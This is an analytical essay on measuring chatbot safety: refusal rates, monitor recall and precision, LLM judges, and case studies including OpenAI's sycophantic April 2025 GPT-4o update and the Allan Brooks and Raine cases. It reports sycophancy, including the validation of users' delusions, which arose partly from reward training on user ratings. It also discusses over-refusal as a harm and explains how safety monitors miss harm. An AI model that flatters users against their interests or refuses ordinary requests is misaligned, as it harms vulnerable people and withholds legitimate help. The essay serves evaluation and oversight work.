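In August 2025, OpenAI described a way of training models that makes refusals harder to count. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had taught earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The decision depended too much on wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same details.

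The newer method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest an alternative. During training, one score between 0 and 1 measures safety and another measures helpfulness, and the model's reward is their product:

reward = safety × helpfulness

With invented scores, three answers to the same risky question might compare like this:

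| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions, including the dangerous details | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A general explanation and safer alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal is safe but gets little, so training pushes the model toward a general explanation. Because helpfulness includes pointing people to alternatives, a well-explained refusal can also score well.

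OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. GPT-5 responds to the fireworks question with an apology, declines to give specific figures, recommends safety standards, and offers to draft a checklist. A phrase list would count this as a refusal, while a judge model might classify it as partial help. Another safe completion might contain no apology and count as full compliance. Refusal rates from before and after the change therefore aren't comparable, even if the same software computed both. Other developers face the same problem as they adopt similar methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

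Yuan and colleagues graded safety and helpfulness separately. They report that the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer, kept safety about the same on openly malicious ones, and made models substantially more helpful. OpenAI was testing its own models, partly with its own automated graders. The helpfulness average includes only safe answers. If a model gives unsafe answers to the hardest prompts, those prompts drop out of its average, so two models' helpfulness scores may be based on different questions.

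### Test prompts and live traffic

Most of these figures come from fixed sets of test prompts. If the refusal rate on a fixed set changes, then the product or the detector has changed. In live traffic, the requests change as well:

refusal rate = (harmful share of requests × share of those refused) + (harmless share of requests × over-refusal rate)

Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and 1% of all requests are harmful. Its overall refusal rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. If the harmful share rises to 3%, perhaps because a news story has made people curious about poisons, the refusal rate rises to about 4.6%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

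This chatbot has a J of 0.88, which is better than Grok 4.20's 0.79 in RefusalBench. Even so, more than two thirds of its refusals in the first case turn away harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more common. The live refusal rate therefore mostly tracks over-refusal and is a poor way to detect the loss of a safeguard. The rate would fall from 2.9% to about 1.9% if the company halved over-refusals, and to about 2.0% if the chatbot stopped refusing harmful requests altogether.

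People's reactions to refusals affect the rate too. Someone who rewords a refused question four times may add five refusals to the log, while someone who gives up adds only one. If users learn which questions the model refuses and stop asking them, the rate falls even though the model would still refuse those questions.

The businesses that build on a model can also change its refusal rate by changing its standing instructions. Weidener and colleagues tested four versions of these instructions on 36 of their prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused no requests under three versions and 86.7% under the other, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% under all four. A developer that sees only the combined refusal rate for all its business customers couldn't easily tell whether a change came from the model or from one large customer's new instructions.

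One remedy is to hold the mix of requests constant. Al Hasan and Biswas did this to compare how often models refused prompts about different groups of people, since some groups appeared more often in toxic prompts. They calculated what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts, which changed rates by up to 2.16 percentage points. A company could compare months by applying each month's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to January's mix of the two. It would first need a classifier to sort live requests into these categories, and the classifier would make mistakes.

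Yuan and colleagues came closer to real use by testing about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. But they chose prompts on sensitive subjects, more than half of them about illegal activity, so their results can't show how often ChatGPT refuses ordinary requests.

### Why refusals are still worth counting

Refusals are much easier to agree on than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models from different companies rate the same answers. The judges' estimates of over-refusal rates were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99), but their estimates of how often the models gave harmful answers were only weakly correlated (r = 0.36). One judge rated 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to toxic prompts as harmful, and the other rated ten times as many as harmful. Refusal rates are a narrow measure, but a company that replaced them with a harm score alone would get results that depend heavily on which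 judge it used.

Simple detection can also work well when refusals are clear. Weidener and colleagues detected refusals of their openly harmful prompts by searching only the first 600 characters of each answer for listed phrases. On a sample of 150 items from the main benchmark, the results matched the panel of judges' labels 97.3% of the time. The method missed four hedged refusals and produced no false positives.

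Over-refusal is itself a harm. Someone who asks about the side effects of a medicine and is refused may go without the information or look for it somewhere worse. Toxicity scores and counts of dangerous answers don't measure this harm, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on both.

A company can get most of the benefit by keeping two fixed sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and reporting the refusal rate on each after every update. It should also have someone grade the answers that weren't refusals.

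## Keyword and classifier flags, and how to estimate what they miss

A monitor flags a message, conversation or account when a listed word appears in it or a classifier's score crosses a threshold. To find out how many problems the monitor missed, somebody has to read unflagged conversations. This can take a lot of reading because serious problems are usually rare.

### What a keyword list catches

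One of the clearest measurements of how well a keyword list works comes from road safety. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports for car crashes that involved a pregnant person. The official form has no box for pregnancy, but officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts. The task resembles chatbot monitoring because both involve looking for something rare in millions of texts.

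Their list contained pregnancy terms, such as "unborn" and "trimester", and everyday phrases that sometimes refer to pregnancy, such as "expecting" and "with child". It picked out 6,840 reports. A model that answers questions with probabilities then checked all of them and confirmed 5,333. It confirmed 97.9% of the reports with a pregnancy term, but only 2.1% of those with just an everyday phrase. The most common false alarm was a driver "expecting" traffic to stop.

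The fragment "pregnan" produced most of the matches and was the only term that matched in 5,112 reports. "Obstetric" and "foetus" matched nothing in nine years. The everyday phrases added 1,424 reports to read, of which about 30 were real cases.

Keyword lists take little compute to run, and anyone can see why they flagged a message. They work best when people nearly always use the same word for a topic. The man who stopped taking his medication wrote about "the tablets", but he could have written "pills" or "meds", or named the drug. A list with all of these words would also flag many people who only want to know what to take for a headache.

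### Thresholds and the review queue

Classifiers can recognize more varied wording, but someone has to choose the score at which they flag a conversation. A hypothetical company has 10 million conversations a month, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its monitor flags 60% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

flags = (10,000 × 0.6) + (9,990,000 × 0.005) = 6,000 + 49,950 = 55,950

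As with toxicity scores, harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by so much that almost nine in ten flags are false alarms (a precision of 10.7%). The monitor also misses 4,000 harmful conversations.

The company could move the threshold. The middle row of the table shows the monitor just described, and the other rows show what might happen at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged | False alarms | Precision | Review time at 2 minutes each |
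|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 199,800 | 3.8% | About 6,900 hours |
| Middle | 6,000 | 49,950 | 10.7% | About 1,900 hours |
| High | 3,000 | 4,995 | 37.5% | About 270 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes about half an hour of review for each additional harmful conversation found, and lowering it from middle to low takes about two and a half hours for each. A company might reasonably decide that this is too much. But if it reports only precision, raising the threshold will look like an improvement even though the monitor catches half as many harmful conversations.

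When there are more flags than reviewers can read, the order in which they read them affects the estimate of precision. Facebook's reviewers, for example, start with posts that are spreading widely, could do severe harm or are likely to break the rules (Kantor, 2020, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it overstates precision, because the posts that reviewers reach are more likely than the rest to be real violations. A random sample of flags avoids this bias. In the example, 1,000 randomly chosen flags would usually give an estimate within about 2 percentage points of the true precision of 10.7%.

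### Why reviewing flags doesn't measure recall

Suppose the company reviews all 55,950 flags and confirms 6,000. If the monitor had missed 40,000 harmful conversations instead of 4,000, its recall would be 13% instead of 60%, but the reviewers could have seen the same queue.

Doctors face this kind of verification bias when they evaluate screening tests. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

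Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that works if doctors also check some of the people who tested negative. Cronin and Vickers illustrate it with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But most patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, while only a tenth of those with a normal scan did. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result:

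cancers with an abnormal scan = 100 × (50 ÷ 75) ≈ 67

cancers with a normal scan = 400 × (5 ÷ 40) = 50

recall = 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

A company can use the same formula, with flagged conversations in place of abnormal scans and unflagged ones in place of normal scans. It must choose which unflagged conversations to read without regard to other signs of harm. If it reads the ones users complained about, for instance, it will probably find more harm than is typical and underestimate its monitor's recall.

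### Auditing unflagged conversations

In the example, 9,944,050 conversations have no flag, and 4,000 of these, or about 1 in 2,500, are harmful. If the company reads 3,000 of the unflagged conversations at random, it will find 1.2 harmful ones on average. The table shows what it would conclude from each result.

| Harmful conversations found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
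|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 3,315 | 64% |
| 2 | 22% | 6,629 | 48% |
| 3 | 9% | 9,944 | 38% |

A single conversation can change estimated recall by more than 30 percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published medical research. One study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected recall of 100%, but the figure would have been 70% if its doctors had found disease in one patient with a negative test.

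An audit that finds no harmful conversations still sets an upper limit on the number of misses. If a share r of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1% of unflagged conversations, or roughly 9,900 misses, so the company's recall could be as low as 38%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. It also advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for that side effect.

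To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, the company would have to read about 240,000 unflagged conversations. At two minutes each, this would take 8,000 hours, more than four times as long as reviewing every flag.

Sampling more heavily where the classifier's score is higher can reduce the work. Suppose 200,000 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold, and 3,000 of the 4,000 misses are among them. The company reads 2,000 conversations from this group and 1,000 from the other 9.7 million. It can expect to find about 30 harmful conversations in the first group. Since it read one in every 100 conversations there, it would estimate about 3,000 misses in that group.

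In the second group, the audit will probably find nothing, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of more than 29,000 misses. If it finds one, that conversation adds about 9,700 to the estimate. A score-stratified audit is therefore a good way to learn about harms that the classifier nearly flagged, but it provides much less information about harms with very low scores, such as bad advice in a cheerful conversation.

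### A large audit in practice

Rafe and Das kept their audit manageable by using the model for most of the reading. It screened a random sample of 499,306 reports that contained none of the listed words and picked out 45. People read 42 of these and confirmed 14. Scaled up to the whole state, this means the keyword list missed about 148 crashes, for a recall of 97.3%.

This estimate is too high if the model also missed some pregnancies. To check, people read 1,446 reports that the model rejected, including all those it came closest to accepting. They found no pregnancies, although one report was unclear. Even so, Rafe and Das could not rule out about 133 more missed crashes across the state.

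Human readers also miss faults. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people look for faults in the same 80 conversations with a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. One found faults in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real faults that one reader had overlooked. An audit with a single reader would therefore probably overestimate a monitor's recall.

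An audit also can't find what the text doesn't mention. Using birth statistics, Rafe and Das estimated that the police reports recorded only about 3% of the expected number of pregnant drivers in crashes. This assumes that pregnant women are as likely to crash as other women of similar age, which may not be true. But the gap is so large that the 97.3% recall clearly covers only the cases officers wrote down. Similarly, reading every conversation won't reveal a hospital admission that the user never mentions.

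### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A company may want to know how common a problem is without reviewing its flags at all. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1978, does this by correcting the flag rate for the monitor's known errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags:

flag rate = (recall × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

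Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.5595% − 0.5%) ÷ (60% − 0.5%), which correctly gives 0.1%. But the flag rate is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. The next table shows this using specificity, the share of harmless conversations that the monitor leaves unflagged.

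| Assumed specificity | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.55% | 0.45% | 0.184% | 18,400 |
| 99.50% (correct) | 0.50% | 0.100% | 10,000 |
| 99.45% | 0.55% | 0.016% | 1,600 |
| 99.40% | 0.60% | Below zero | None |

Lowering the assumed specificity by 0.05 percentage points cuts the estimate about sixfold. Lowering it by another 0.05 points makes the estimate negative, which is impossible for a true rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the estimator to correct a model's judgments, reports zero when the estimate is negative. Someone could easily mistake that zero for good news on a dashboard. To measure specificity to within 0.05 points, the company would need people to label about 76,000 harmless conversations.

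An error in recall matters much less. If the company thought recall was 50% instead of 60%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.12%. The denominator equals Youden's J, the statistic that compares refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and it becomes a problem only when the monitor is barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

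The estimator is no help if a monitor never flags anything. An automatic check on Zhang and colleagues' ordering chatbot passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 separate defects in them. When the flag rate is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true number of defects.

Rafe and Das avoided the problem of rarity by applying the estimator only to reports with a listed word, about 78% of which involved a pregnancy. They estimated the cases outside this group separately and added them. The company in the example could similarly review a random 1,000 of its flags to estimate how many of all its flags are real, which would be about 6,000, give or take 1,100. Dividing that number by recall gives the total number of cases without requiring the company to know specificity. The company still needs a good estimate of recall, which means auditing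 unflagged conversations.

### Imperfect judges

Companies increasingly use language models as judges to do this reading. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, ask how a company can use a judge that makes mistakes and still be confident that a model's failure rate is below some limit.

In their method, people label a small set of answers, perhaps 100, and the judge labels the same answers. Comparing the two shows how often the judge catches real failures and how often it wrongly fails a good answer. The judge then labels a much larger set, perhaps 10,000. The company adjusts its limit to allow for the judge's mistakes:

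adjusted limit = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × limit

Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of good answers. The adjusted limit is 10% + (80% × 25%) = 30%, because this judge would fail 30% of the answers from a model whose true failure rate is 25%.

The company has estimated the judge's accuracy from only 100 answers, so it isn't enough for the judge's figure to be just below 30%. Feng and colleagues subtract a margin from the 30% to allow for this uncertainty. If 25 of the 100 answers were failures, the margin is about 5 points, so the judge has to fail fewer than about 25% of the answers before the company can conclude that the true rate is below 25%. Nearly all of the margin comes from the small human-labeled set, so having the judge read another 10,000 answers would hardly reduce it.

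A judge can make the test worse. By Feng and colleagues' formula, if a model's true failure rate is 20%, the judge just described is slightly more useful than the 100 human labels alone, but a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 20% of good answers is less useful than those labels alone.

In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method kept the risk of wrongly approving a model close to the intended 5%. It was better than human labels alone at recognizing models that deserved approval, as long as the judge was good. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It adjusts the failure rate in the human-labeled set according to how the judge's results differ between the two sets.

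These experiments concern fairly common failures, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less accurate for rare ones. If the limit were, say, 0.2%, the monitor with 10 million conversations would also fall far short of their requirement for a useful judge, because its false alarms heavily outnumber the harmful conversations.

### Using two monitors to estimate what both missed

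Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and a company can use it with two monitors:

estimated total = (cases found by monitor 1 × cases found by monitor 2) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that catches 5,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations, and that 3,000 of these are among the 6,000 that the first monitor caught. The estimated total is 6,000 × 5,000 ÷ 3,000 = 10,000, which is correct, and the company can calculate it without reading any unflagged conversations.

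This works only if the monitors are independent, so that a conversation missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. In practice, some harms are hard for any monitor to recognize. If half of the harmful conversations are blatant and half are subtle, the results might look like this:

| | Blatant (5,000) | Subtle (5,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by monitor 1 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
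| Caught by monitor 2 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Caught by both | 4,050 | 150 | 4,200 |

Each monitor catches as many conversations as before, but the estimated total falls to about 7,100. Together, the monitors have found 6,800 different harmful conversations, so the company would think it had missed only about 300 when it had really missed 3,200.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied a version of the formula to a keyword search and a search by meaning. Out of 2,000 prediction markets (where people bet on future events), the first search flagged 49 and the second 56, with 30 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 91 relevant markets, compared with the 75 the two searches found. The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a reliable total, because the two searches may tend to miss the same markets.

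*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether two AI-text detectors that work in different ways make independent errors. Their false alarms were independent. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text, the detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the roughly 5,422 expected by chance. But they tended to miss the same AI-written examples.

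The overlap was larger for two detectors from the same developer. On one benchmark, the developer's commercial detector missed 36% of the texts its open detector had missed, but only 4% of those the open one had caught. If a company builds both of its monitors from the same training data or the same base model, their misses will probably overlap in a similar way.

Independence is guaranteed if the second "monitor" is a random sample that people read, as Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. They used this approach to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence, combining hospital reports with a random sample of 200 medical records. A simple version of their formula is:

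estimated total = known cases + (new cases in the random sample ÷ share of the population sampled)

If the company reads 3,000 of its 10 million conversations and finds one harmful conversation that the monitor missed, the estimate is 6,000 + (1 ÷ 0.0003), or about 9,300. The formula is sound, but the estimate again depends on one or two conversations.

### Facebook's two percentages

People can easily confuse a company's success rate with its recall, as Facebook's figures on hate speech show. Its "proactive rate" for hate speech was 23.6% in late 2017, about 95% by late 2020 according to Kantor, and over 97% a year later. These figures don't mean that Facebook's software caught nearly all hate speech.

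In 2021, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released internal documents that gave a very different impression. One of them, quoted in Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content*, estimated that the company "may action as little as 3-5% of hate". Both figures can be true because they are shares of different totals:

proactive rate = hate speech removed before a user reported it ÷ all hate speech removed

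action rate = hate speech acted on ÷ all hate speech on the platform

If users posted 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removed 4,000 of them, its action rate would be 4%. If its software had found 3,880 of those 4,000 before anyone complained, its proactive rate would be 97%. That rate would rise to 100% if Facebook stopped responding to complaints.

Haugen complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled investors and the public. The complaint's title, quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, contrasts the two percentages. Facebook disputed this. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*, company spokesman Andy Stone said that the low figures left out other measures, such as showing posts to fewer people. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, a Facebook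 vice president, wrote that the company set a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. He also acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

Rosen argued that people should judge Facebook by prevalence instead. The company estimates prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of the posts that people see. Hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020, and about 0.05% three quarters later. This is much better evidence than the proactive rate because the sample includes posts that the software missed. It also shows that a large company has the resources to review posts its software didn't flag.

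Prevalence also has limits, because it counts views rather than posts. A viral post greatly affects the figure, but a threat seen by only a few people in one town barely does. Facebook's owner, Meta, still publishes both prevalence and the proactive rate in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, where it defines the proactive rate as a share of the content it acted on.

### Flags that led to no action

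Even a correct flag does nothing unless someone acts on it. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the ordering chatbot, a language model read 220 conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of these notes described mistakes with the customer's order or its confirmation, but the model could score only whether the chatbot understood the customer, used the brand's tone of voice, and personalized its answers. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about order or confirmation mistakes under tone of voice.

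None of the 125 notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the company had never connected them to the final check. That check failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The study covers a single product, and its conversations came from a program designed to produce difficult cases, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But a company that measured this system's recall by its final result would conclude that it needed a better model, even though the model had already detected many of the problems.

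A much more serious allegation of this kind appears in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm content. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the complaint, 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

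OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

If the alleged figures are right, the choice of threshold would have mattered a great deal for any single message, since only 6% of the flagged messages scored above 90%. It would have mattered less if OpenAI had counted flags by account, because one flagged message could be a song lyric or a question for a school essay, but hundreds from the same person are hard to explain that way. The figures don't show whether anyone at the company reviewed the messages.

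OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the lawsuit became public, says classifiers automatically block answers that go against the model's safety training. It admits that some content got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was, and says OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds. It also describes a small team that reviewed the conversations of users planning to harm others and could ban accounts or contact the police. It mentions no similar team for users at risk of harming themselves, and says OpenAI was not referring those cases to the police, out of respect for the users' privacy.

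## User ratings, and harm that builds up over long conversations

A self-harm classifier detects only the kinds of message its makers had in mind. User ratings are more flexible, because someone can press thumbs-down for a reason nobody at the company thought of. But people rate an answer by how it seems at the time, so they may like an answer that harms them or fail to notice harm that builds up over weeks.

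### What a rating records

A company can summarize its ratings with a simple formula:

positivity rate = thumbs up ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down)

The formula leaves out everyone who presses neither button. Suppose 900 users are satisfied and 100 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company gets 9 thumbs up and 5 thumbs down, a positivity rate of 64%, although 90% of its users are satisfied. If the dissatisfied users then stop using the chatbot, the rate rises to 100% even though the answers have not improved.

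Ratings also come too early to record slow harm. The man who stopped taking his tablets would probably have given the chatbot's congratulations a thumbs up. If he relapsed a month later, he would be unlikely to look for the old conversation and change his rating.

Usage figures have a similar weakness, since he came back to the chatbot for weeks and would have counted as a loyal user. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI pays attention to this measure because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, for example of a programmer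 who uses it for work every morning, but people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also return daily.

People also tend to like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In one question from research published in *Science*, someone had left trash hanging on a tree branch in a park without trash cans (Fortune, 2026). ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a can. People on a Reddit forum answered that the park expected visitors to take their trash home.

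In a Stanford experiment, more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, including some that researchers had modified to be less agreeable. Volunteers who got sycophantic answers felt more justified in their actions and were less willing to make up after an argument, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and more often said they would ask it for advice again. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have preferred the sycophantic chatbot, even though it left people less willing to make up.

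### Patterns that no single message shows

A check of one message at a time has a different problem, because a harmful pattern can consist entirely of harmless messages. Suppose a chatbot agrees with half of what people tell it in ordinary conversations. In 1 conversation in 1,000 it slips into flattery and agrees with 90%. A monitor that sees one agreeing answer learns almost nothing, since the chance that it comes from a flattering conversation rises only from 0.1% to 0.18%. If the monitor sees 20 answers and 18 of them agree, the chance is about 61%. (Each agreeing answer multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each disagreeing one by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.)

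A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because a company that flagged every agreeing answer would flag about half its traffic. Counting agreements across a conversation works better, though not as well as the calculation suggests. Agreement is harmless when the user is right, and because answers in a real conversation influence the ones that follow, 18 agreements are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be.

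Researchers sometimes have good reason to judge answers separately. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) tested how models respond to simulated people in crisis. It hid the earlier conversation from the classifier that rated each answer, because a classifier that had just read nine bad answers might judge the tenth too harshly. Instead, the classifier received a description of the person's situation, which a live monitor doesn't have.

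They also generated the person's messages in advance, so the messages were the same whatever the model answered. That makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out part of the danger, because a real user whose suspicion gets an enthusiastic "yes" may return with a bigger one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. The table lists the main checks, and its safety result is from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

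| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
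| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, even though the company had told its models in writing to avoid it. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a method for testing it already existed.

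OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few experts' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users in the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, because an A/B test compares two versions on randomly chosen users, so a difference in ratings is real evidence about what people prefer. A tester who says a model feels off can't say by how much, or how many users would agree.

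But average ratings, like average toxicity scores, can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 10,000 people each leave one rating in a test, and seven of them are at risk of losing touch with reality. If the new version harmed all seven, and they all noticed and switched from thumbs up to thumbs down, the positivity rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Eight other people switching to thumbs up would outweigh that. In practice, some of the seven would probably prefer the new version.

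The ratings were also part of the cause. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI then used these ratings again to judge the result, so the A/B test partly measured how well the model had learned to please people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, while the lack of a test for sycophancy is an example of the streetlight effect.

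The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before the release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B test results.

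Users on social media noticed the flattery at once. One of them pitched a joke business, a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT saw potential in it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began fully reverting to the earlier version on Monday. Users' written complaints, rather than their average ratings, exposed the problem within days.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to treat behavioral problems, including deception and personality faults, as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B test looked good. In its first statement, quoted in Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, OpenAI had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

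The March version, which OpenAI restored as the default, was itself a problem. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version. A monitor that compared each version only with the one before it would have shown a return to normal.

### What OpenAI's investigators were looking for

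OpenAI had signs of trouble before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders got a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these emails brought the new behavior to the company's attention.

OpenAI's team for investigating misuse of ChatGPT was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company didn't see how widespread the disturbing conversations were. If the allegations in the Raine lawsuit are right, software was already scoring messages for self-harm, but the scores were of little use without investigators looking for them.

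These priorities were reasonable for a company worried about criminals and propagandists, but they all concern people who misuse a chatbot. The people who wrote to Altman weren't breaking any rules. They also thought the conversations were wonderful, so probably few of them would have pressed thumbs-down.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Reporters can find such cases only when someone comes forward, so the true number may be much higher. The count also doesn't show what role the chatbot played in each case.

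OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it still watches usage closely. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The Allan Brooks transcript

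One of the best-documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

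Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript. As Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler concluded that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Unlike a toxicity classifier, these measured the right kind of behavior, so the missing step in this case was acting on the result.

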